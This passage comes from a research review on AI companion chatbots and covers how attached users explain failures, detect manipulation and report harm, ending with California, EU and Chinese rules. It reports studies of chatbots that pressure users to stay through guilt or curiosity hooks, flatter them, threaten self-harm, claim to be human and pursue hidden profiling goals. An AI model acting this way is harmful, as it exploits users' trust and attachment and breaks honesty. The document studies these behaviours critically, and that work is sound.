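| Complains that it never got an answer | 1.46 | 11% | 60 |
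| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 6% | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 21% | 70 |

The last column comes from people who only read an exchange, and the other figures come from people who chatted with Jessie. The promise of one more thing drew more than twice as many further messages as any other reply, but those messages were short. People wrote about 17 words on average after it, compared with 16 after Jessie grabbed their arm. The researchers' headline increase of up to 14 times is in the number of messages. Time spent in the chat rose about sixfold, from 16 to 98 seconds. Curiosity statistically accounted for part of this effect, and anger accounted for some of the extra messages that all five manipulative replies produced. Enjoyment and guilt didn't account for any of it.

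When researchers asked, people who read an exchange rated all five messages as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. But the message promising one more thing made them no more likely to say that they would abandon the app, warn others about it or hold the company liable. De Freitas and colleagues think such tactics escape scrutiny because people perceive little harm in them, which is different from failing to notice them. It's unclear whether the people who stayed to talk to Jessie noticed the manipulation, because the researchers asked a different group to rate it.

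Many of the people who kept writing were still trying to leave. Across 250 of these conversations, three-quarters of the participants repeated that they were going, and 43 percent were polite about it. One person answered Jessie's pleas with "You have been more than enough". After a quarter of an hour, this is more likely to be ordinary manners than role-taking.

Some participants discussed the study on Reddit, where they called the chatbot "clingy", "whiny" or "possessive". One wrote that it reminded them of an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide. By describing the chatbot's personality, these participants accurately identified the pressure it put on them. Replika users did much the same when they called their companions toxic. Users can therefore recognise manipulation by explaining a chatbot's behaviour in terms of a mind, at least if they have had unpleasant experiences with similar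 people.

These findings don't show how people would respond to a companion they loved. In an experiment with 1,160 people, the researchers compared conversations of 5 and 15 minutes and found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after both, but ten extra minutes is a weak test of closeness. Guilt had no effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it may matter much more after a year.

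### What attached users suspected

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were between 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared diary material, mostly screenshots of their chats.

One participant had been with an AI companion on the Chinese app Maoxiang for between one and two years. When she said good morning and told him she loved him, he kept asking whether she meant it or only wanted him to meet some need of hers. He still expressed doubt after she swore that she loved him. "It felt like deep down he was really insecure," she said.

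Chen and Hiniker treat such demands for care as a way of making users depend on the product. The participant's explanation instead gives her a reason to reassure the companion, which keeps the conversation going. She did consider the company's role, saying that his unprompted messages might partly be "the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". She then reasoned that a companion can feel alive only while a user is talking to it, so it has good reason to fear being ignored. She was right that nothing happens between messages, but that also means the companion can't be waiting anxiously for the next one.

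She also recognised false claims. When she felt lonely on a trip, she sent the companion a photograph of the place, and he recommended a nearby Hunan restaurant that he said he had visited on a business trip. She knew he had made this up to suit his persona, but it still comforted her, and she may not have wanted knowing to change that. "I truly felt that I was no longer lonely in that moment," she said.

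Another participant connected her AI boyfriend's behaviour with money. When they argued, he would block her, and she would use up her free messages winning him back. "Then you have to pay for more," she said. Yet when he promised to find her if he ever entered the real world, she concluded that he "probably really did love me". Like the Replika users who separated their companions from Luka, she could suspect the business without suspecting him. Suspecting a company may therefore do little to help users resist pleas that seem to come from their companion.

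A third participant noticed coercion and ended the relationship. Her Character.AI companion insulted her, told her what to wear and threatened to kill himself if she left. She was frightened even though she knew he wasn't a real person. Another user had based the character on a figure from a book who had a mental illness, so the threat may have come from the persona rather than from any attempt by the company to keep her as a user.

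Chen and Hiniker conclude that these products are designed to hold on to their users. They infer this from what the chatbots wrote and how people experienced it, because they had no access to the companies' instructions or training goals. The interviews also can't show how much manipulation the participants missed, since people are unlikely to write a diary entry about a message that never seemed suspicious.

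### Flattery that passes for politeness

If researchers know in advance which messages are manipulative, they can measure how often people miss the manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave 34 people eleven short scenarios, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. The participants were aged 18 to 29 and used language models regularly, but the researchers didn't select them for being attached to a chatbot.

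Almost all of the 34 participants noticed the blatant cases. Thirty-one objected when a chatbot playing a Disney princess turned sexual with a 14-year-old, 31 objected to product recommendations the user hadn't requested, and 29 objected to a chatbot that posed as a licensed counsellor. But only 19 noticed a reply with needless detail, and 17 noticed excessive flattery.

Participants often missed flattery because they expected a chatbot to be nice. One woman, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would believe a chatbot that placed her in the top 1 or 2 percent for intelligence. Others recognised flattery and liked it. One described it as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

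In another scenario, the chatbot praised a user for stopping their medication. One participant found the praise "heart-warming" until she read the neutral reply, which urged the user to talk to a doctor. Then she asked, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and felt that the first answer had deceived her. Users at home seldom have a second reply to compare, and no interviewer asks them about manipulation eleven times in a row, so they may miss more deception than the participants did.

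Shi and colleagues count how often people flagged the manipulative replies but not how often they flagged the neutral ones, so the results can't separate sensitivity from criterion. People who didn't flag the flattery may have been unable to tell it from courtesy, or they may have seen the difference and thought it too small to call manipulation.

Companion users might find flattery even harder to classify, because compliments and agreement are part of what they want from the product. We can learn little about companion users from the high rate for sexual messages, since that scenario involved a child and a cartoon character. An adult who has chosen a romantic companion can't treat every intimate message as a warning sign.

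Shi and colleagues also suggest that users' folk theories affect what they notice. People who think a chatbot intends to persuade them may extend trust or empathy to it, as they would to a person. People who think it merely predicts text may resist its influence, yet overlook subtle manipulation. The study didn't test either idea, but the second is a useful caution about mechanical explanations. When a chatbot urges a user to stay, "It's only predicting the next word" is true, but accepting that explanation can keep the user from asking what the company trained the model to do.

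### A chatbot with hidden goals

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes a chatbot with goals that its users didn't know about. The researchers built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it over an average of 26 days. Participants knew that Day was an AI, although it was instructed to present itself as human. They didn't know that a second model was writing a psychological profile of each of them and setting goals for the next conversation.

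Day also followed one of two hidden strategies, either pursuing a subject in depth or changing the subject readily. The researchers switched strategies on set dates without announcing it, and 18 of the 22 participants encountered both.

Eleven participants said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it asked so many questions. They were right that they were being steered, but didn't know where the steering came from. But one participant mistook an undisclosed setting for consideration for their feelings. They thought Day had learned that they didn't want to go deeper, when the strategy in use at the time never went deep with anyone.

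At the end, the researchers showed participants their profiles and Day's goals. One said he'd had "no clue" that Day had goals, and another called Day "the mastermind of our conversation". Several still said afterwards that Day "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". This may be shorthand, and it fits quite well here because Day's instructions told it to seek depth.

False claims to be human were easier to catch. Day told one participant that it had eaten leftover pizza. When she asked how an AI could do that, it replied, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day". Five participants objected when Day described doing physical things. One of them called it lying and said its claim to have had lunch made the conversation less immersive. Chen and Hiniker's traveller reacted differently to an invented meal, perhaps because it came from a partner whose persona she had long accepted.

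Yun and colleagues were studying how people experience control in a conversation, so they didn't ask participants to say when the strategy had changed. The number who sensed an agenda, eleven, therefore can't be treated as a detection rate. They also recruited participants through personal networks and didn't seek out people who were attached to a chatbot.

### Warmth and sycophancy

Training a model to be warmer can increase the number of false statements its users need to notice. Shi and colleagues summarise research by Lujain Ibrahim and others in which training language models to be warm and empathetic made them more sycophantic and less reliable, especially when users expressed vulnerability. Dohnány and colleagues describe an experiment in which training for empathy made chatbots more likely to promote conspiracy theories, give incorrect information and endorse users' mistaken beliefs.

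People who turn to an AI companion for comfort often write to it when they are upset, when a warm model appears to be least reliable. Warmth might also make them less alert to errors, but the training experiments measured what models wrote, not whether readers noticed the errors. It is plausible that these users encounter more errors and notice fewer of them, but this remains a guess until someone measures both in the same conversations.

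Some habits that serve people well with each other work badly with chatbots. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people judge a speaker's reliability partly by how sure they sound, but chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Users also tend to underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are.

Sycophancy can lead users to suspect deception where there is none, as well as to miss real deception. A user who asks "Are you manipulating me for the company?" may get a false confession, as a frightened Replika reviewer did. In a simulation by Dohnány and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Over 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. No people took part, so the simulation can't show what a user would come to believe, but it illustrates how a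 suspicious question can prompt a suspicious answer. Questioning the companion is therefore a poor way to check for deception.

### Attributing a mind and trusting what it writes

The idea that mental explanations weaken scrutiny seems to assume that people trust a chatbot more if they think it has a mind. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined this assumption in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They distinguished attributing experience, such as emotions and consciousness, from attributing intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. Dohnány and colleagues report that, in a general-knowledge task, people's views of the chatbot's intelligence predicted changes in their beliefs better than their views of its consciousness did.

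A user who thinks her AI companion has feelings may be no more inclined than other users to accept its answers to factual questions. People often treat each other this way. A woman can be sure that her husband loves her and still look up the dose of a medicine after he tells her.

However, the experiment covered general knowledge and did not test whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people more likely to believe its claims about itself, such as "I was lonely all day without you", or to comply when it says that it needs them. Such claims matter most in a manipulative farewell. A user who believes that her companion has feelings has already accepted most of what she needs to believe that it was lonely.

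### The rerouting of ChatGPT in 2025

Attached users sometimes notice quickly that something is wrong. In September 2025, OpenAI tested a system that could pass a ChatGPT message to a different model when the conversation became sensitive or emotional. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that people couldn't turn the system off and that it wasn't clear when a switch happened. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for her companion could share a painful memory and get an answer from another model.

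On 2 September, OpenAI mentioned a routing system for "acute distress". According to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an independent account of the episode, it became clear on 27 September that the system did more than handle such distress. An investigation posted on X used telemetry (technical data from the service) to show that ChatGPT was sending some conversations to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety.

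The next day Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing such a system. In his statement, which Simon Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley said the company had seen "the strong reactions to 4o responses". He said the switch applied to one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. The Decoder notes that the switch was obvious only to users who asked.

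BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* points out that GPT-4o had devoted users. Many of them had demanded its return the month before. They were well placed to notice the safety routing system because they knew how GPT-4o usually wrote and because the system acted on the emotional messages that people send to a companion. One angry user complained of "silent overrides", a correct mechanical explanation. Turley's statement suggests that the replies themselves had aroused suspicion, but it took telemetry to confirm what was happening.

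The episode shows that a community containing many attached users could uncover an undisclosed change, but not how well an individual attached user could do so. Nobody appears to have counted the people who received a rerouted reply and noticed nothing unusual, or those who wrongly blamed rerouting for a dull answer. The people who analysed the telemetry may not have been attached to a companion.

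In the OpenAI forum post *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, Diana (2025) wrote that GPT-4o had lost the emotional nuance that made it stand out, and asked OpenAI to forward the problem to the team that tunes the model. She cared about the model's emotional depth and still described its loss as a technical fault. She may have detected a model change or the router, or she may have had a run of flat replies by chance. Without OpenAI's records, we can't tell whether her report was a hit or a false alarm.

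ChatGPT later labelled some of these switches. The Decoder reported that people who had selected GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 received answers marked "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", sometimes after only harmless romantic language or a complaint about work. Users who see that label can tell that the model was switched without having to notice a change in their companion's voice.

### Causal links that remain untested

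No study appears to have shown that attached users miss deception because they explain a chatbot's behaviour by mental states. Researchers would first have to show that attachment makes people readier to believe a chatbot, as closeness seems to do between human partners. They would also have to show that users who attribute a chatbot's plea to insecurity become less likely to recognise it as pressure, and not merely more sympathetic to the chatbot. It is also unknown whether role-taking keeps attached users in conversations they want to leave, or whether learning the mechanical cause of a lapse helps people spot manipulation later.

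An experiment could test whether explaining a companion's pleading in mental terms affects how well users notice manipulation, without sending anyone a new manipulative message. Long-term users would collect replies their companions had sent when the users said goodbye. They would then be randomly assigned to read a mental explanation of why companions plead, such as insecurity, a mechanical explanation, or an unrelated text. Everyone would then flag the replies that seemed designed to keep them talking. If the mental explanation led users to flag fewer replies, both manipulative and ordinary, without changing d′, a measure of how well they distinguish the two, it would have made them more trusting. If d′ fell, the explanation would have made them worse at telling manipulative replies from ordinary ones.

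Testing the effect of attachment itself would be harder, because researchers can't randomly assign people to form a year-long attachment to a chatbot. They would also need a defensible way to decide which replies were manipulative. De Freitas and colleagues relied on two readers who agreed almost every time, but readers can't tell from the wording of a reply whether the company, the persona or chance produced it.

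## Effects on reporting harm

A user who recognises that her AI companion has manipulated or insulted her may not tell anyone who can act on it. A harm report is a complaint to a company, regulator, court, researcher or public forum about a harmful output or effect. How she explains the failure could affect whether she makes one. People rarely file complaints about a partner's bad mood, so she may not report the failure if she sees it that way. But attached users also blame companies, sometimes loudly.

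### From a harmful event to a report

For a report to have any effect, the user has to notice the event, call it harm, hold someone responsible, find a channel and submit the report. The recipient then has to believe the user. Many events go unnoticed. Half of the 34 people in the study by Shi and colleagues missed a chatbot's excessive flattery, even though an interviewer asked them to look for manipulation.

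Small losses at each step add up to a large one. Suppose, as an illustration, that a chatbot causes 1,000 harmful events. Users notice 60 percent of them and consider half of those harmful. They blame the product for half of the events they consider harmful, and they find a channel and submit a report for a fifth of the events they blame on the product. The number of reports is then

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 30.

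Now suppose that users start to explain more of these events by the companion's moods, so that the share they blame on the product falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The number becomes

1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 15.

Report counts can't be read as rates of harm. If a chatbot does as much harm as before but the company receives half as many complaints, the company may think the product has improved. Publicity about a lawsuit could double the number of reports because more people would learn where to complain.

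Reports don't always follow this order. A user can report a bug without considering it harmful, and a family member can report something the user never noticed.

No study appears to have measured reporting rates by type of explanation, so the table lists possibilities for the six kinds of explanation in the forgotten funeral example.

| Explanation | Step it might affect | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
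| Emotion | Calling the event harm | The user comforts the chatbot and reports nothing |
| Coping | Submitting the report | She gives it time, and may have lost the conversation by the time she complains |
| Personality | Holding someone responsible | She blames the character, then puts up with it, leaves it or warns other users |
| Interference by the company | Holding someone responsible | She complains about the company's restrictions rather than the chatbot's message |
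| Hidden human operator | Being believed | She reports a spying employee, and the company dismisses the whole complaint |
| Mechanical cause | Calling the event harm | She reports a bug, or fixes the problem herself and tells nobody |

Mental explanations could also increase reporting. A user who thinks her companion was cruel on purpose may be more hurt than one who blames chance, and more willing to call the event harmful. Mechanical explanations can discourage reporting if they attribute the failure to something the user did, such as letting a chat grow too long. We don't know which of these effects is larger.

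Researchers can avoid the problem by testing chatbots themselves, because they then know how many conversations took place. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested Replika and three Character.AI characters (a bully, a friend and a therapist) with invented users in a suicidal crisis. It counted a conversation as high-intensity harm if it had at least five red flags. Depending on the invented user, 30 to 100 percent of conversations reached that threshold when the user was having suicidal thoughts, and 70 to 100 percent when the user was planning suicide.

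Each of these percentages comes from only ten conversations, so 30 percent means three conversations. The tests also can't show how often real users have such conversations, but their results don't depend on whether anyone complains.

### Attached users who blame the company

Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, found many attached users who blamed the company for harm rather than simply excusing the product. In November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 adults from eight Reddit forums about AI companionship. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on products including Replika, Nomi.AI, Kindroid, Character.AI and ChatGPT.

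The harm participants reported most often was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing content. One participant used a Nomi.AI companion called Lauren mainly to think through emotions. After a couple of weeks, Lauren began bringing up a sexual fetish. The participant tried every remedy that Reddit users suggested, then deleted the companion. Another participant had lasting nightmares after companions introduced language about sexual violence. A third described companions that announced the user had "unlocked" secret features that didn't exist.

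Participants also blamed companies for their safety measures. When ChatGPT moved one participant's conversation into a safety system, the tone changed and a blue badge appeared below the reply. The participant said this was like a punishment and felt stigmatised for having a feeling. Another said filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about women's sexual health. One preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which gave legal or medical cautions without changing how the chatbot talked.

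A safety measure can itself lead users to report harm. A company would misread such a report by treating it as evidence of dangerous content, or by dismissing it because the measure worked as designed.

Participants also recognised slower harms, such as dependence and flattery. One said she could see how emotionally dependent she was on ChatGPT. Two called companions "yes men" and said they had to ask explicitly for criticism. Another offered the mechanical explanation that a chatbot works only from what the user tells it and so can reinforce a distorted view of her life. This explanation led her to watch her own use more closely rather than to complain.

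Recognising harm didn't make these people give up AI companions. They set rules, such as keeping role-play separate from their own lives or reminding themselves that they were talking to a language model. One participant compared a program that promises to help with everything to a demon in a fairy tale, and didn't tell it their real name or any personal information. Some accepted the loss of privacy because they thought it was too late to prevent it. Two participants with the technical skill ran models on their own computers.

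Some participants did leave particular products. The one who deleted Lauren tried other companions, and another left Nomi.AI because its developers had become confrontational with people who raised problems. A user can leave a company and still be attached to the idea of an AI companion.

Stigma made it harder to talk about harm. After one participant posted a screenshot of a conversation with her companion, strangers called her psychotic. She also described receiving death and rape threats. Members of a support group called a therapist who had an AI companion "double-crazy". Eom and colleagues argue that such reactions leave users with fewer people who could help them judge what has happened. The reactions could also discourage reporting, because users who complain about a companion reveal that they have one.

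A few participants had tried to complain and were met with blame or silence. The participant who deleted Lauren said that when people raised problems on companion forums, a lead developer would tell them they must have said something the AI picked up on. The participant also said developers deleted negative posts and blocked people who asked questions in good faith. A Replika moderator sent another user a "wall of legalese" and suggested the user had probably tried to get round the app's restrictions. The participant who had felt punished by ChatGPT's safety system filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

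The developer's reply explains the failure mechanically and blames the user. It may sometimes be correct, because one ambiguous remark might be enough to change the subject. But it wouldn't explain why the model kept returning to that subject after the user objected. The company could learn more by checking its records of the conversation than by asking the user whether she had secretly wanted it.

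These interviews are good evidence that people can be attached to a companion and still hold its maker responsible. Participants blamed OpenAI for a model change that one of them described as having a companion "ripped out of my arms".

The interviews can't show how common this is. People who volunteer for an interview about companion AI may have thought about it more than most, and one of the forums, r/ChatbotRefugees, appears from its name to be for people who have left a platform. Eom and colleagues set out to challenge explanations that blame users' psychology. They defined "direct platform failures" as harms that participants attributed to the platform's design, so that category doesn't show how often users blamed something else. They didn't check participants' accounts against company records. Only a few participants described making a complaint, so the study provides much better evidence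 about blame than about reporting.

### When attachment produces protest or silence

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when a company or organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, and it can make them more willing to complain if they think they can change things. But a company has less reason to listen to people it knows will stay.

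Hirschman was thinking mainly of loyalty to the organisation, but an attached user may love her companion and despise the company that runs it. She can't easily move the companion elsewhere, because the company controls the model and often the stored memories. One participant interviewed by Eom and colleagues said that losing a companion would be very tough, and that they would then look for another platform. People less attached to a platform were more open to switching, especially if they could keep their conversation history or the companion's specifications.

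Attachment is most likely to produce protest when the company threatens the relationship, as in the campaign to save GPT-4o, which temporarily brought the model back. A user who sees an update as an attack on her companion has a strong motive to complain on the companion's behalf, and she can blame the company. Explaining the AI's behavior in terms of a mind can therefore make users more likely to complain.

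Complaining about the companion is riskier. If a user reports that the companion described sexual violence, the company may add a filter that also stops it from being affectionate. Replika users could have learned this in February 2023, when their companions turned cold soon after the Italian order, and Chinese users could have learned it from the closures of 2026.

Some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed had similar concerns about restrictions. One supported intervention in cases of suicide or paedophilia, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI". Another had spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after an update and remained wary of losing it. Such fears are plausible, but the researchers don't quote anyone who withheld a complaint because of them, and no study appears to have measured how often this happens.

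The Reddit posts about AI romance that Chang and colleagues analysed include both protest and discussion of leaving. Of the 847 posts about platform governance, users complained about filters or policies in 169, expressed dissatisfaction with updates in 133, discussed alternative platforms in 123, and wrote about limited features or moving elsewhere in 137. Users who ask about another app don't necessarily leave, and some may mention it mainly to put pressure on the company.

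These complaints are mostly about things that companies have changed, restricted or taken away. Users who make them are defending the relationship, whereas reporting a companion's cruelty might endanger it. If a company receives many complaints from attached users about its filters and few about the messages those filters are meant to stop, it could conclude that the filters are too strict. That might be true, but the complaints alone aren't enough to show it.

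### Reports by users and by people close to them

People who don't recognise that a chatbot has harmed them can't report it, but their families might. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) compared people's reports of harm to themselves with reports made by others. They analysed accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. After removing duplicates and responses with too little detail, they had 95 accounts from people describing harm to themselves and 90 from others, mostly close relatives and partners.

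Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each of the 185 accounts and found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102. In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four of the second-hand accounts described a death by suicide.

| Feature of the account | First-hand (95) | Second-hand (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 31% | 84% |
| Loss of insight | 22% | 60% |
| Relationship breakdown | 19% | 48% |
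| Belief that the AI was conscious | 17% | 46% |
| Delusions | 48% | 62% |
| Admission to hospital | 20% | 22% |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 38% | 26% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21% | 4% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21% | 1% |

"Loss of insight" means the person couldn't recognise that their beliefs or experiences were part of an illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why second-hand accounts mentioned most kinds of delusional belief more often than first-hand accounts did. In terms of the reporting steps, someone who is certain that her chatbot has become conscious and chosen her for a mission has noticed everything it wrote but doesn't call it harm, while her husband may call it harm without having read any of it.

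The forms probably account for part of the difference. The form for relatives and friends included direct questions about whether the person had become isolated and whether they had said the AI was conscious, alive or a real person, but no question about what the chatbot had written. This could explain why only one second-hand account included a claim that the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with 20 first-hand accounts. Relatives may also have had no access to the conversations.

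Morrin and colleagues also suggest that second-hand accounts may describe more severe or conspicuous cases. The four suicides fit this idea, although suicides can only be reported second-hand. The similar rates of hospital admission count somewhat against it. Involuntary admissions were also similar, with eight in each group.

Relatives don't always notice what happens to children. Of the 13 accounts about someone under 18, 12 were first-hand. This is a small sample, drawn only from people who chose to contact a support group, but it suggests that a reporting system designed only for parents would miss some cases.

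The 185 accounts can't be used to test whether mental explanations suppress reporting. The raters recorded whether people believed the AI was conscious, not how they explained a particular failure. The collection also leaves out people who never connected their harm with a chatbot, since they wouldn't have filled in a form. Most accounts weren't about companion apps. ChatGPT featured in 126, Character.AI in 15 and Replika in one. Companionship was the most common reason for using a chatbot, but the raters recorded it in only 37 accounts, and romantic attachment in 15.

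Nobody verified the accounts, and the raters sometimes disagreed about their content. Etienne Brisson, who runs the Human Line Project, is one of the paper's authors, though researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis. The authors treat the results as an early signal and warn against using them to estimate how common such harm is or to determine what caused it.

### Where reports go

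Users can report the same event in several places, and each tends to collect a different kind of case.

| Channel | What it offers | Why its counts are hard to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| App-store review | A public warning that other customers can read | Reviews are short, and people who have rejected the app are more likely to write them |
| Company form or report button | A route to the people who hold the conversation records | Companies seldom publish the complaints, and may file a harmful message as a bug |
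| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Evidence that the agency can use to look for unfair or deceptive business practices | The complaint reflects what a consumer believes happened |
| Lawsuit | Possible compensation, and a way to make a company disclose records | Few people have the money, the evidence and a serious enough injury to sue |
| Incident database | A public record that researchers can search | Such databases depend heavily on press reports, which favour dramatic cases |

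Researchers can find accounts of harm outside formal reports. Namvarpour and colleagues found 800 complaints of sexual harassment by Replika in app-store reviews. A user who writes "creepy, deleted it" in a review warns other people but gives the company little to help it find the conversation.

The FTC doesn't resolve individual complaints, but it can act when many of them describe the same practice. A single user may see her companion's pleading as a sign of his insecurity. If hundreds of people report the same plea at the same point in a conversation, an investigator has a reason to look at the product's design. The users don't have to agree on an explanation, as long as they recorded what the chatbot wrote and when.

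Lawsuits, some of the best known brought by bereaved parents, have drawn attention to the most serious cases. Eom and colleagues mention a Florida mother whose teenage son killed himself in 2024 after months of intensive conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Her lawsuit alleged that the platform's design had contributed to his death. The boy's attachment couldn't prevent that report because his mother made it, but an adult who lives alone may have nobody to report the harm for them.

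One event can appear in several places. A lawsuit leads to news stories, which can then lead to an entry in an incident database and many app-store reviews. Adding up reports from all these channels would count that event more than once and still miss most of the events that users explained to themselves and forgot.

### Duties in California

California has two laws on companion chatbots, and neither yet requires companies to publish how many complaints they receive. The first, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) think this definition is likely to include some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps.

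Under this law, operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. From 1 July 2027, they must also send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention a yearly report that gives the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describes their procedures. The report may contain only this information, so it excludes complaints about cruelty, manipulation or sexual messages.

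Referral counts will be as hard to interpret as complaint counts. A company that is good at recognising suicidal users will report more referrals than one that misses most of them. The office will publish the data, so readers might think the more careful company is the more dangerous one.

Users injured by a violation of the law can also sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A user has to connect her injury to something the law required of the operator. Complaining that "he was cruel to me" isn't enough, though the conversation she is complaining about might show that the operator had no working crisis procedure.

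Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* describes as coaching by ChatGPT. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), creates two new reporting channels.

From 1 July 2027, any operator that lets children use its companion chatbot must give third parties a public way to report incidents that concern a child's safety. The law doesn't say whether a child who uses the chatbot counts as a third party. By 1 January 2028, the state's Attorney General must set up a public channel for consumers' complaints about companion chatbots. Although the law is about children, the wording of this duty isn't limited to them, so adults should be able to use the channel too.

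The law sets no deadline for answering reports and doesn't require operators to publish how many they receive. Independent auditors will have to examine how operators comply with the duty to provide a reporting channel, but the first audits aren't due until 2029. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so many specialised companion apps probably won't have to be audited before then.

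Adam's Law also affects what counts as a reportable failure. Operators that allow children to use a chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from telling a child that it is conscious or capable of emotion, and from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. If an operator fails to do this and a child suffers actual harm as a result, the family can sue, though emotional harm counts only if the child's distress is serious. Today a child might take a message such as "I was lonely without you" as a reason to feel guilty, but under the law it could support a legal claim.

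If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must also keep the records that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. Those records could help to establish whether a message came from the persona, a missing memory or something the child had written. This provision does not require operators to keep such records when the user was an adult.

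### Complaints under the EU AI Act

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, lets people complain to the relevant market surveillance authority if they have grounds to suspect that someone has broken the Act. Authorities must take these complaints into account in their supervision. Complainants don't need to have suffered harm, so a user's partner or a charity could also complain.

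Where the complaint goes depends on who built the model. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office handles complaints about systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and about AI within very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT appears to be in the first group because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and its models. A complaint about a small companion app that runs on another company's model would normally go to a national authority. Many users don't know which model their companion runs on.

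The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires complainants to give their name, contact details and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. Only people with a professional connection to an AI company can report anonymously. The AI Office treats complaints as confidential, but having to give a name may still deter users who have faced the kind of harassment that Eom and colleagues describe.

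Some of the Act's rules could apply to companions. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with AI. A user whose companion insists that it is human might have grounds for a complaint. The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, though a single message pressuring a user to stay in a conversation is unlikely to meet that standard.

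The Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for doing so. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the code gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and also sets a deadline for reporting serious harm to a person's health. The two days start when the company becomes aware of the problem, so a duty of this kind may have no effect if the people affected never tell the company.

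Users can't use the AI Office's complaints tool to allege that a model provider has broken these rules. The Commission has a separate channel for that, which is open to companies that build products on someone else's model, such as the maker of a companion app, but not to the app's users.

The Act also sets incident-reporting duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education, but companionship isn't on the list of high-risk uses. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the rules for listed uses won't apply until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. For most companion apps, the authorities will depend largely on complaints from users and the people around them. A user who thinks her companion begged her to stay because he was lonely would not see an infringement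 to report.

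## What warnings, change notices and reporting forms can change

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the risks of companion chatbots by requiring reminders that the chatbot isn't human, hoping to change what users believe about it. A notice about a memory limit or a model change would correct a user's explanation of a particular failure, and a better complaint form would help once the user had decided to report it. Software that scans conversations for signs of trouble doesn't require the user to explain anything. Reminders are the most widely required of these measures, but the evidence that they help attached users is weak.

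### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

Twelve US states have laws on companion chatbots, and all 12 laws require operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table gives the main rules that now apply in New York, California, the EU and China. It draws on the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law* (2025), the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

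| Place | What users must learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| New York | They are not communicating with a human | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours |
| California, all users | The chatbot is artificial | If a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human |
| California, known minors | The chatbot is not human, and they should take a break | At least every three hours |
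| EU | They are interacting with AI | Unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person |
| China | They are interacting with AI | In general, with pop-up reminders for users who show signs of excessive dependence |

China also requires providers to tell users who seem dependent how long they have been chatting, after every two hours of continuous use.

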